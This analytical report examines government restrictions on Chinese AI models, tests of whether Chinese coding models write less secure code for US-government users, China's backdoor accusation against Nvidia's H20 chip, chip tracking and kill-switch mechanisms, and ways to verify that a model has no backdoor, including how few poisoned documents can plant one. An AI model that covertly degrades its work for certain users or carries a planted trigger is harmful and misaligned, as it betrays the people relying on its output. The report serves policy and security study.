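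| New York, February | Governor's ban | Downloads to state devices | Surveillance, data harvesting and censorship |
| Virginia, February | Executive order | State devices and state-run networks | Protecting the state's operations and information |
| Czech Republic, July | Government ban | Any DeepSeek service in public administration | Data security |
| Netherlands, by July | Ban for civil servants | The app | Policy on countries with an offensive cyber programme |

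Eight of these eleven measures are based wholly or mainly on the fear that information will reach China. The US Navy, Australia and the Netherlands gave more general security reasons. Hidden behaviour in the model is not the stated reason for any of the eleven. An agency could avoid the danger that most of these governments described by running the weights on its own servers. It would still face at least some of the censorship that worried Taiwan and New York, because DeepSeek's training put that into the weights.

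The US House Select Committee on China reached similar findings in April 2025. Its report, summarised in PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, concluded that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company and manipulates its model's answers to fit Communist Party propaganda. An evaluator can check both claims without finding a backdoor trigger.

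A supplier can also fix privacy complaints by changing its policies, but that wouldn't resolve a suspicion about its model's weights. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The country's data protection authority dealt separately with the public app. New downloads stopped in mid-February after DeepSeek acknowledged neglecting some of the country's privacy rules, and they resumed at the end of April.

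The data argument also applies to products that aren't Chinese. India's finance ministry asked its employees to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work because either could expose confidential documents. Jim Coyle of the security company Lookout told Government Technology that millions of apps communicate with servers in China, and that states should block such traffic generally instead of singling out one or two famous apps. He suspected that the choice of apps was partly political.

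At least one federal department has considered DeepSeek's model separately from the company's service. The Department of Energy barred DeepSeek from widespread use but had two of its national laboratories study it. An official said afterwards that the department might approve some elements, according to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek*.

### Restrictions that reach the weights

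In June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in both houses of Congress. The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, as saying that "hostile AI systems have no business operating inside our government". The Senate text of the bill, U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), is milder than his statement. A federal council would list any AI that a foreign adversary had developed, and each agency would "review and consider" the listed systems for exclusion and removal. Agencies could make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical functions.

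The list would depend entirely on where a model came from. An owner could get a model removed only by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, and the council would have to agree. A Chinese developer could not get its model removed by opening its training records or passing a security test. The rule would make sense if no test could clear a rival's model, but it would also give the developer no reason to submit to testing. The bill has made little progress, and in mid-2026 PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* still listed the House version as in committee.

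Congress did pass a narrower ban in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, requires the Pentagon to remove "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed, including successors. It does not distinguish between an app and downloaded weights. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department, though the secretary can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research, testing or critical missions.

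For other Chinese developers, the secretary only has to consider issuing guidance to exclude models that pose a national security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes section 1532 more broadly than the statute is worded, as a ban on systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. Another section of the act requires the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

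A ban for civilian agencies followed on 24 July 2026, when the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, signed an order that bars them from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. The department made the order public on 19 October. It was issued under a 2018 law that has a federal council review risks from suppliers and recommend action to the secretary, who then decides. The order is in force, and the secretary must review it every year.

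The Homeland Security order also covers third-party tools "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). An American software company that ran DeepSeek's weights on a server in Ohio and sent nothing to China probably still couldn't sell the resulting tool to the tax office.

Most of Mullin's reasons don't apply to that company. He wrote that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the law gives the government wide powers to demand it, and that prompts from officials could carry sensitive information there. He also objected to DeepSeek tracking users online and collecting their personal details. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of these privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

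Two of the department's other grounds do concern the model. It warned that DeepSeek could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. It also said that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. But IBTimes UK reports that the department supported this claim by citing research that found several critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those vulnerabilities are a good reason not to install the app, but they are hardly evidence about the model's weights.

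The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for their own systems. The orders give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The government may have classified evidence about the weights, but outsiders can't assess it.

A narrower order covering only the hosted service would be hard to enforce, because an agency that buys a finished product may not know which model it contains or where that model runs. A broad order also spares agencies from inspecting weights, which they probably lack the staff to do. These are good administrative reasons for a broad order, but they would justify excluding any supplier whose service the government distrusted, whether or not its weights were safe.

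### White House deliberations and the House report

Limits on private companies would go much further, and the White House has reportedly considered them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites an Axios report that officials had been considering several measures since 2025. The government could sanction Chinese laboratories or publish warnings about the security of their models. The president could also order American companies that host Chinese models to meet security standards, and make them legally liable. The Commerce Department drafted rules in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Supporters of tighter limits regained influence after personnel changes and the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

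One source told Axios that the administration might focus on possible backdoors and security flaws instead of banning the models outright. A ban would face legal trouble because the weights are freely available online. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security both thought that using procurement rules and publishing findings about security risks would be more workable.

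The US administration reportedly put off adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with China (Tom's Hardware, *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*).

In November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. They made 12 recommendations, none of which has become law. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak lists many of them. The most important would ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Others would set standards for identifying a model's origin and require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product.

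The proposed ban would apply whether or not data left the country, so it needs a different justification from the app bans. The chairmen argue that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that ordinary security evaluations may not detect the problems. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and replies that any AI system, wherever it was made, may have risks that are hard to detect.

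Uren is right about detection, since a scanner that misses backdoors in a Chinese model will miss them in an American one. But a buyer can reasonably be more suspicious of one model than the other before scanning them. A rival state may have a motive to sabotage another country's ministry and the legal power to make a company help. If a ministry puts the chance of a backdoor at 10% for a rival's model and 0.1% for a domestic one, the rival's model is still about a hundred times more likely to contain one after both pass the same scan. These percentages are illustrative, and the committees' published case would be stronger if it included evidence of how likely a rival's model is to contain a backdoor.

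To look for actual harm, the committees questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also requested documents and received classified briefings. The report did not establish that these companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or an unauthorised disclosure. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary commercial use, but it gives little information about a backdoor aimed at a defence ministry, which would have no reason to activate during such use.

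### Tests of Chinese-made models

The US government has tested DeepSeek's models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to GovCon Exec's *NIST Review*, CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, in fields from software engineering to cybersecurity. CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that they posed risks to developers, consumers and national security.

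These results are evidence of weaknesses that anyone can observe. A model with poor security is dangerous to deploy even if its maker meant well, so a buyer should take the finding seriously. But a lower average score doesn't indicate a backdoor, since a saboteur would want the model to perform well. CAISI's finding also concerns models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

A test by Booz Allen Hamilton, an American government contractor, addresses the fear of sabotage more directly. In May 2026 the company put five coding models through more than 2,800 trials to see whether they worked differently for different customers. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes the design. The testers posed as developers for a US defence contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defence contractor and asked the models to write, audit and modify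 code. In one test, each model built an internal administration console for a generic user and again for a US government agency. The testers ran the models both through cloud services and on their own machines, and the models wrote about 460,000 lines of code in total.

The testers also measured how often each model refused to write code for tasks involving subjects the Chinese government treats as off-limits, such as Taiwanese independence.

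| Model | Developer | Security flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government | Refusals on politically sensitive tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | About 130% more | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | A smaller increase | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | A smaller increase | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | No increase, and the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five | 32% |
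| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Fewer | 2% |

A 130% increase means that Qwen3-Coder left about 23 flaws for the government for every 10 it left for a neutral user. The flaws were often in code that looked correct, so a hurried reviewer could miss them. Qwen3-Coder's behaviour resembles that of the hypothetical coding model that wrote weaker code for a defence ministry. However, Booz Allen states that its evidence does not show backdoors or that the flaws were inserted deliberately, and it calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

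There are other possible explanations. Government software may need more elaborate permissions and records, which make programs longer and leave more room for mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude wrote more secure code for the same persona. Perhaps Anthropic's training made Claude more careful when the stakes seem high, and Alibaba's training didn't do the same for Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder might also have learned from old, insecure government code. In either case the flaw would be accidental, but it would still be a good reason for the US government not to use the model.

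Booz Allen itself links the behaviour to how developers build the models, including training data subject to Chinese information controls and methods for steering the models' responses. On this account, training a model to be cautious about certain political subjects might also unintentionally make it write worse code for customers it associates with those subjects.

The refusal figures give this explanation only weak support. MiniMax refused most often, but Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase in flaws. DeepSeek refused only 8% of the sensitive tasks but wrote worse code for the government, while Kimi refused four times as often and its code for the government was no worse. If political training caused the extra flaws, refusal rate is a poor measure of that training. Four models are also too few to settle the question.

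Five models are also too few to show an effect of nationality. Three of them wrote worse code for the US government. If nationality made no difference and the three were a random selection, there would be a 40% chance that the one American model was not among them. Kimi, a Chinese model, scored better overall than the American model, which also makes it harder to infer a model's safety from its maker's country.

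Like the hypothetical defence ministry, an investigator could test Qwen3-Coder further by changing one feature of the prompt at a time. The investigator could compare prompts that name an American agency, a Chinese one, and a government in which Beijing has no particular interest. If the flaws rose equally for all three, the model would seem to be just bad at writing government software.

The refusals are much easier to classify. A model that refuses to write code for a Taiwanese independence group has an open political slant, which the user notices immediately. MiniMax repeatedly refused to check the security of code for a US weapons system, which would frustrate a defence contractor but doesn't put a hidden weakness in the weapon. Chinese law requires models and their output to reflect "Core Socialist Values", so any model also built for the Chinese market can be expected to have some slant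 of this kind.

The findings don't match the restrictions very well. Qwen3-Coder did worst in Booz Allen's trials and already ships inside several widely used programming tools, but the Homeland Security order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. Booz Allen recommends that the government block all Chinese and other untrusted models by default in its own systems and in critical infrastructure. That would cover Qwen3-Coder, but it would treat Kimi the same way despite their very different results. Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation and government technology services, so it stands to gain from stricter checks. The best remedy would be for someone without such an interest to repeat the trials.

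### Prudence or commercial protection

Supporters of the bans see them as a sensible precaution against an uncertain risk. When the House inquiry began, Moolenaar said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). The inquiry's published findings don't identify any such vulnerability. But a government doesn't need proof of sabotage to refuse a product, especially when sabotage would be hard to detect and a decent alternative exists.

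A rough calculation shows that even a small suspicion of a backdoor may justify a ban. The House report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy access online. Suppose a defence ministry could use a Chinese model for $1 million a year or an equally good American one for $30 million. Banning the Chinese model would cost it $29 million a year. If sabotage would do $10 billion of damage, the ban is worth the money if it prevents at least a 0.29% yearly chance of sabotage. If the ministry still saw a 1.3% chance of a backdoor after a clean scan, the ban would be worth the money only if the supplier had more than about a 22% chance of using the backdoor that year.

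A delivery company with $100 million at stake would need a yearly chance of 29% to justify the same expense. This is a fairly strong argument for treating ministries and private companies differently, as the American measures so far have done. The Homeland Security order doesn't stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, and the defence act binds contractors only in their work for the Pentagon.

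Critics think the restrictions also protect American companies from cheaper competitors. The Decoder argues that limits on Chinese models would preserve the market dominance of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the administration has reason to care because AI companies are driving much of the rise in American share prices. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted a policy of "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", in which soft guidance and public warnings create enough regulatory risk that regulated businesses avoid Chinese models. Such a policy would need no proof of a backdoor in any model, because a bank's lawyers would worry as long as nobody could rule one out.

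Cursor told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. No law requires it to do so. Cursor may also have commercial reasons, since its new owner, SpaceX, is developing a competing family of models.

The lawmakers deny that protecting American companies is their main purpose. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that their letter to Anysphere described the issue as "not simply market competition" but the risk that American software, including the government's, would come to depend on models shaped by Chinese strategic aims. Dependence is a separate danger from sabotage, because a country could rely on models with no backdoors and still suffer if the supplier stopped releasing new ones. Helping domestic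 producers would reduce that danger, so a security policy and an industrial policy could look the same here.

The House report's proposals include a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren thinks this is the report's best idea. He thinks the greater risk is that American laboratories can't compete, because Chinese models are good enough and far cheaper. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Subsidising American alternatives would make a ban less costly, and could reduce the use of Chinese models even without a ban.

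Commercial protection is a weaker explanation for the early bans abroad. In 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that only the United States and China could build AI at scale. If he was roughly right, Australia and the Czech Republic had no leading developer to protect. They may have been following an ally, but they also had a clear reason to keep official documents off servers in China.

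How a government treats harmless uses could help distinguish the two motives. A prudent government might let a weather office run a Chinese model on an isolated machine to translate public documents, since a backdoor could do little damage there. Under the Homeland Security order, an agency that wants an exception has to explain why it is warranted, for example by a critical function or the national interest, and outline other ways to reduce the risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The examples of sufficient reasons don't include a low chance of harm. That omission fits protection slightly better than prudence, but it also fits a wish for a simple rule.

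The State Department said that Chinese models advance Beijing's narratives and censor dissent. China's embassy in London called the claim baseless and malicious. But China can be suspected of the same mixed motives, because its regulator must approve every generative AI service offered in the country and has approved no American frontier model.

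## China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip and its warnings about American models

China's best-known charge of a hidden backdoor concerns an American chip rather than a model. Nvidia developed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. In April 2025 the US government stopped the sales anyway by requiring an export licence "for the indefinite future". Nvidia expected the rule to cost it up to $5.5 billion, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

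US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May, and eight House members from both parties followed on 15 May. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the bill would mainly require makers of AI chips to include location-verification technology in them before export. The sponsors wanted to catch smugglers who send restricted chips to China through other countries. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill also left open the possibility of remote kill switches later.

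The Trump administration reversed the H20 ban in mid-July. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors that a manufacturer could activate with a special signal. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for confidential posts. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for exploring location verification on advanced chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

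### What the regulator alleged

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's short statement in full. The regulator alleged that "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips had recently been exposed. It pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and location features in exported chips, and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature". Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the regulator told Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold to China and to submit supporting materials.

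The regulator did not claim to have found a backdoor in an H20. A company may have a mature technology without putting it into a particular product, and the translations blur this distinction. In TRT World's version, the experts revealed that Nvidia's chips "have" the technologies, which sounds much more like a finding.

The regulator may have been thinking of remarks by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who has designed chips. Before the bill appeared, Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. That is a fair reason to question Nvidia, but Foster was describing components that could support tracking. He wanted a new law because nobody was yet using them to enforce export rules.

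A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a far greater threat. The regulator began a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese firms became wary of them.

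### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued this at greater length in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

Reber argues that a built-in control that can disable a chip is a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so an attacker who learned to operate the control could do enormous damage. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, through which the US National Security Agency offered strong encryption while preserving government access. Researchers found flaws that let others tamper with the system, and the government backdoor undermined users' confidence in it.

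He also rejects comparing a hardwired kill switch to the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it. He considers the switch more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

These are good reasons for Nvidia not to build a kill switch and for American lawmakers not to demand one, but they reassure a Chinese buyer less. The US government announced the Clipper Chip publicly, so its failure suggests that a known backdoor drives customers away. It doesn't show that a government wouldn't order a secret one, or that a company under such an order could admit it.

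### What happened to the H20 and the chips after it

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August 2025 that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices "over the past few weeks" discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work. The regulator had summoned Nvidia only 12 days earlier, so some of these notices may have gone out before it had studied the company's answer. The H20 brought in about $50 million in the quarter that Nvidia reported that November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). That was less than 0.1% of the company's revenue.

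No one, including the regulator, appears to have published technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Proof that America had sabotaged its own exports would be extremely useful to Beijing, so the lack of published proof is some evidence that Chinese engineers found nothing. However, China might keep such a discovery secret to protect its inspection methods.

The regulator had asked Nvidia to prove that the H20 had no backdoor, but it did not publicly specify what proof would be enough. Nvidia could have submitted circuit designs, test records and the source code of its firmware (the basic software that controls a chip). These documents would describe the chip Nvidia claims to make, so China would still have had to check that the delivered chips matched them. Nvidia would also have given trade secrets to a government that supports its competitors. A company accused of hiding a backdoor in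 an AI model would have the same problem.

The dispute then moved to a stronger chip, the H200. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. One condition was that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before export, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington meant the tests to verify performance and security, but a suspicious Chinese buyer could see the stop in the United States as another opportunity for tampering.

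That same month, China restricted H200 imports to "special" cases such as university research. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 chips each, but about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

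### How a chip could report its location or stop working

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to find a chip's rough location without a satellite receiver. The method uses "landmark servers" at known places. A server sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

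Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves little because network congestion also causes delays.

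Chip tracking can work on existing hardware. Developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips, and two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Shutting a chip down requires an additional mechanism. Foster has proposed that a chip verify a licence before running. The maker could sign each licence with a secret key, and the chip would not start without a valid signature. A saboteur could instead hide a circuit triggered by a secret signal, much like the signature-check backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed for models. The table compares the three mechanisms.

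| Mechanism | What it needs | Could the owner notice it before it does harm? | What happens if the owner cuts the internet connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location check by signal timing | A secret key in the chip, and software that answers the servers | Yes, by monitoring network traffic | The chip cannot report |
| Licence check at start-up | Hardware or firmware that refuses to run without a valid licence | Yes, because the chip needs a licence from the first day | A permanent licence keeps working, but one that needs online renewal eventually lapses |
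| Secret shutdown signal | A hidden circuit or altered firmware | Probably not | The signal could still arrive inside data that the chip processes |

China's regulator treated tracking and shutdown as one risk, though a buyer can deal with them quite differently. Isolating a data centre protects it well against tracking but poorly against a hidden shutdown signal.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking software

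When China summoned Nvidia, the Chip Security Act had not advanced since its introduction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a lighter version that did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, still called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports Foster's later statement that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not confirm his account.

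Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who say congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but it has not yet. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor the inventory. Infobae says site inspections and sworn statements would be acceptable alternatives to a signal from the chip. Nothing in the bill would let anyone disable a chip. Foster plans to propose his licence requirement separately next year.

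Nvidia meanwhile built its own tracking software, now called Fleet Intelligence. It unveiled the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring temperature, power use and faults in data centres. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install it themselves, that its code is open to inspection, and that it can show a chip's location but can't disable the chip or change how it works.

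In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use the tool, which had been optional, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to some AI cloud providers elsewhere outside the United States, so that they can show American auditors where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips.

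None of this contradicts Nvidia's denial, since software that a customer knowingly installs is not a backdoor. But Reber had defended user-controlled software partly by saying it was optional, and for some customers it no longer is. A Chinese official who doubted the company in 2025 would probably feel vindicated about tracking, although the shutdown charge remains unsupported.

The bill could not have altered any H20 that Nvidia had already made, but an openly debated proposal was enough to raise suspicion of a product already on sale, because Beijing learned from the debate what influential Americans wanted and thought feasible. This suspicion has some basis, but it puts open governments at a disadvantage, since a state that discussed such measures only in secret would give its rivals less to cite. If Congress debated remote controls for exported AI models, even purely to stop theft, foreign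 ministries would have reason to doubt the American models they had already installed.

### Whether a chip is easier to inspect than a model

A chip is easier to inspect for backdoors than a model is. Each circuit should have a purpose, and an inspector with the engineers' plans can question any that seems to have none, but a model's weights come with no comparable plans. China also knew which two functions it was looking for in the H20. A tracker has to transmit data, which network monitoring can detect, whereas a model can do harm through the output that the recipient asked for.

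In other ways the chip is harder to inspect. An advanced processor has tens of billions of transistors, and photographing them requires stripping the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. The results apply only to that chip. Today Headline's *China fears Nvidia chips could track, trace and shut down its AIs* relays a warning from Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, that saboteurs could insert malicious code while a chip is being manufactured, packaged or tested. Any of 10,000 chips could therefore differ from the one inspected. Firmware updates can also change a chip's behaviour after inspection.

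The recipient of a model can confirm within minutes that two copies of the weights are identical, run as many copies as it likes and test them without damaging anything. The weights stay the same until the recipient replaces them, so a ministry can preserve exactly what it inspected, which a buyer of chips cannot easily do. But the ministry has a much weaker idea than the chip buyer of what a clean result would look like.

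### Security, bargaining or support for Chinese chips

The security explanation fits the early events fairly well. The Ministry of State Security had issued its general warning ten days before the summons, and the notices to companies were strictest about government work, where a tracker or kill switch would be most dangerous. China also had good reason to worry even if the chips had no backdoor, because Washington had cut off new H20s in April 2025 by changing a licensing rule.

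The timing suggests that bargaining may also have played a part. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington allowed the sales. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports a similar theory about the January limits on the H200, which some observers thought Beijing had left vague to keep its options open in negotiations. But bargaining alone doesn't explain the later restrictions well, because China kept limiting imports after Washington had allowed sales of the H20 and then the better H200. If China was still bargaining, it must have wanted some other concession.

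Support for domestic chips best explains why the restrictions lasted. Two days before the summons, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, and commentators thought strong demand for the H20 could hurt Huawei's competing Ascend chips. By early 2026, according to BGR, the authorities had considered making AI developers buy a share of their processors from Chinese makers. By then, Chinese firms had ordered about two million H200s for the year. These companies evidently did not fear a backdoor enough to give up Nvidia's chips, so the pressure to avoid them came mainly from the state.

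China's motives are hard to separate because dependence on a rival's chips is a security risk, as American lawmakers say of dependence on Chinese models. The backdoor accusation may have been sincere, but the policy no longer depends on it, because China would still have a reason to favour Huawei even if Nvidia could prove that its chips had no backdoors.

### American models in China

China controls foreign models mainly by controlling who may offer them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules also cover services offered from abroad, but they exempt companies and research institutes that use a model without offering it to the public. Like most Western bans on DeepSeek, they apply more clearly to a service than to model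 weights on a private server.

Jiang (2026) notes in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that neither Anthropic's Claude nor OpenAI's GPT models officially support users in mainland China, so the lack of an approved American frontier model does not mean that China tested one and found a backdoor. The assessment is also largely about content, including whether a model's answers conform to official values, so it would be a poor way to find a secret trigger.

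Many Chinese developers use the American models anyway, through resellers called relay platforms in China, which pass customers' requests to the model's maker and return the answers. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found resellers openly offering Claude on shopping and messaging sites for as little as a tenth of the official price.

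The Ministry of State Security warned about these platforms on 8 June 2026. According to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*, it described four risks:

- Some platforms store users' data without proper encryption, or sell it to other developers for training.
- Some secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for.
- Criminals may use backdoors in a platform to put malicious code on users' devices and steal passwords or take remote control.
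- Some platforms send data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose state secrets.

The backdoors in the ministry's warning are data collection and ordinary malware in the resellers' systems, not behaviour that Claude or GPT learned in training. Model substitution by resellers is more relevant to anyone worried about hidden behaviour, because a customer who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't know which model to check for a backdoor.

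In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, described Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He was concerned that outsiders could use such models to find weaknesses in Chinese systems, a danger that exists even if no Chinese office installs an American model.

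Chen Yixin published the article shortly before talks between American and Chinese officials on AI risks. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, took it as a signal that Beijing would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). If Gao is right, Beijing would resist an American offer to share a frontier model even if Chinese inspectors could confirm that the model had no backdoor.

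## How a supplier could prove a model clean, and how a recipient could limit the harm

China's regulator never said publicly what would prove that Nvidia's H20 had no backdoor. The supplier of an AI model can offer more evidence than a chipmaker, because it can document how it trained the model or let the recipient take part in the training. Most of the evidence it could offer would reveal some of its secrets.

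| Offer | What it could show | What the supplier would reveal | Is it possible for a frontier model today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and code | What the supplier says it used | Its data, code and methods | Yes, but it proves little |
| A record of training that the recipient can partly recompute | That this data and code produced these weights, apart from small deviations | The same, plus snapshots of the unfinished model | Not yet, since the best recent method has only reached 2 billion weights |
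| The same check on hardware that both sides trust | The same | Little beyond the verdict | No, because nobody has built such a data centre |
| A joint training run | That the recipient saw everything that went into the model | Nearly everything it knows about training | Perhaps, but there is no known case between rivals |
| Methods in place of a model | Nothing, because the recipient trains its own model | Its methods | Yes, if the recipient has enough chips and data |

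### Why clean data and code are not enough

Access to the training data helped auditors a great deal in the secret-loyalty experiments, but about 3% or more of that data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor. If a frontier dataset has 10 trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens each, that is one document in 40 million. A person who read one document a second would need about 317 years to read the whole dataset. An automated filter is much faster, but the supplier could have run the same filter first and kept only the poisoned documents that passed.

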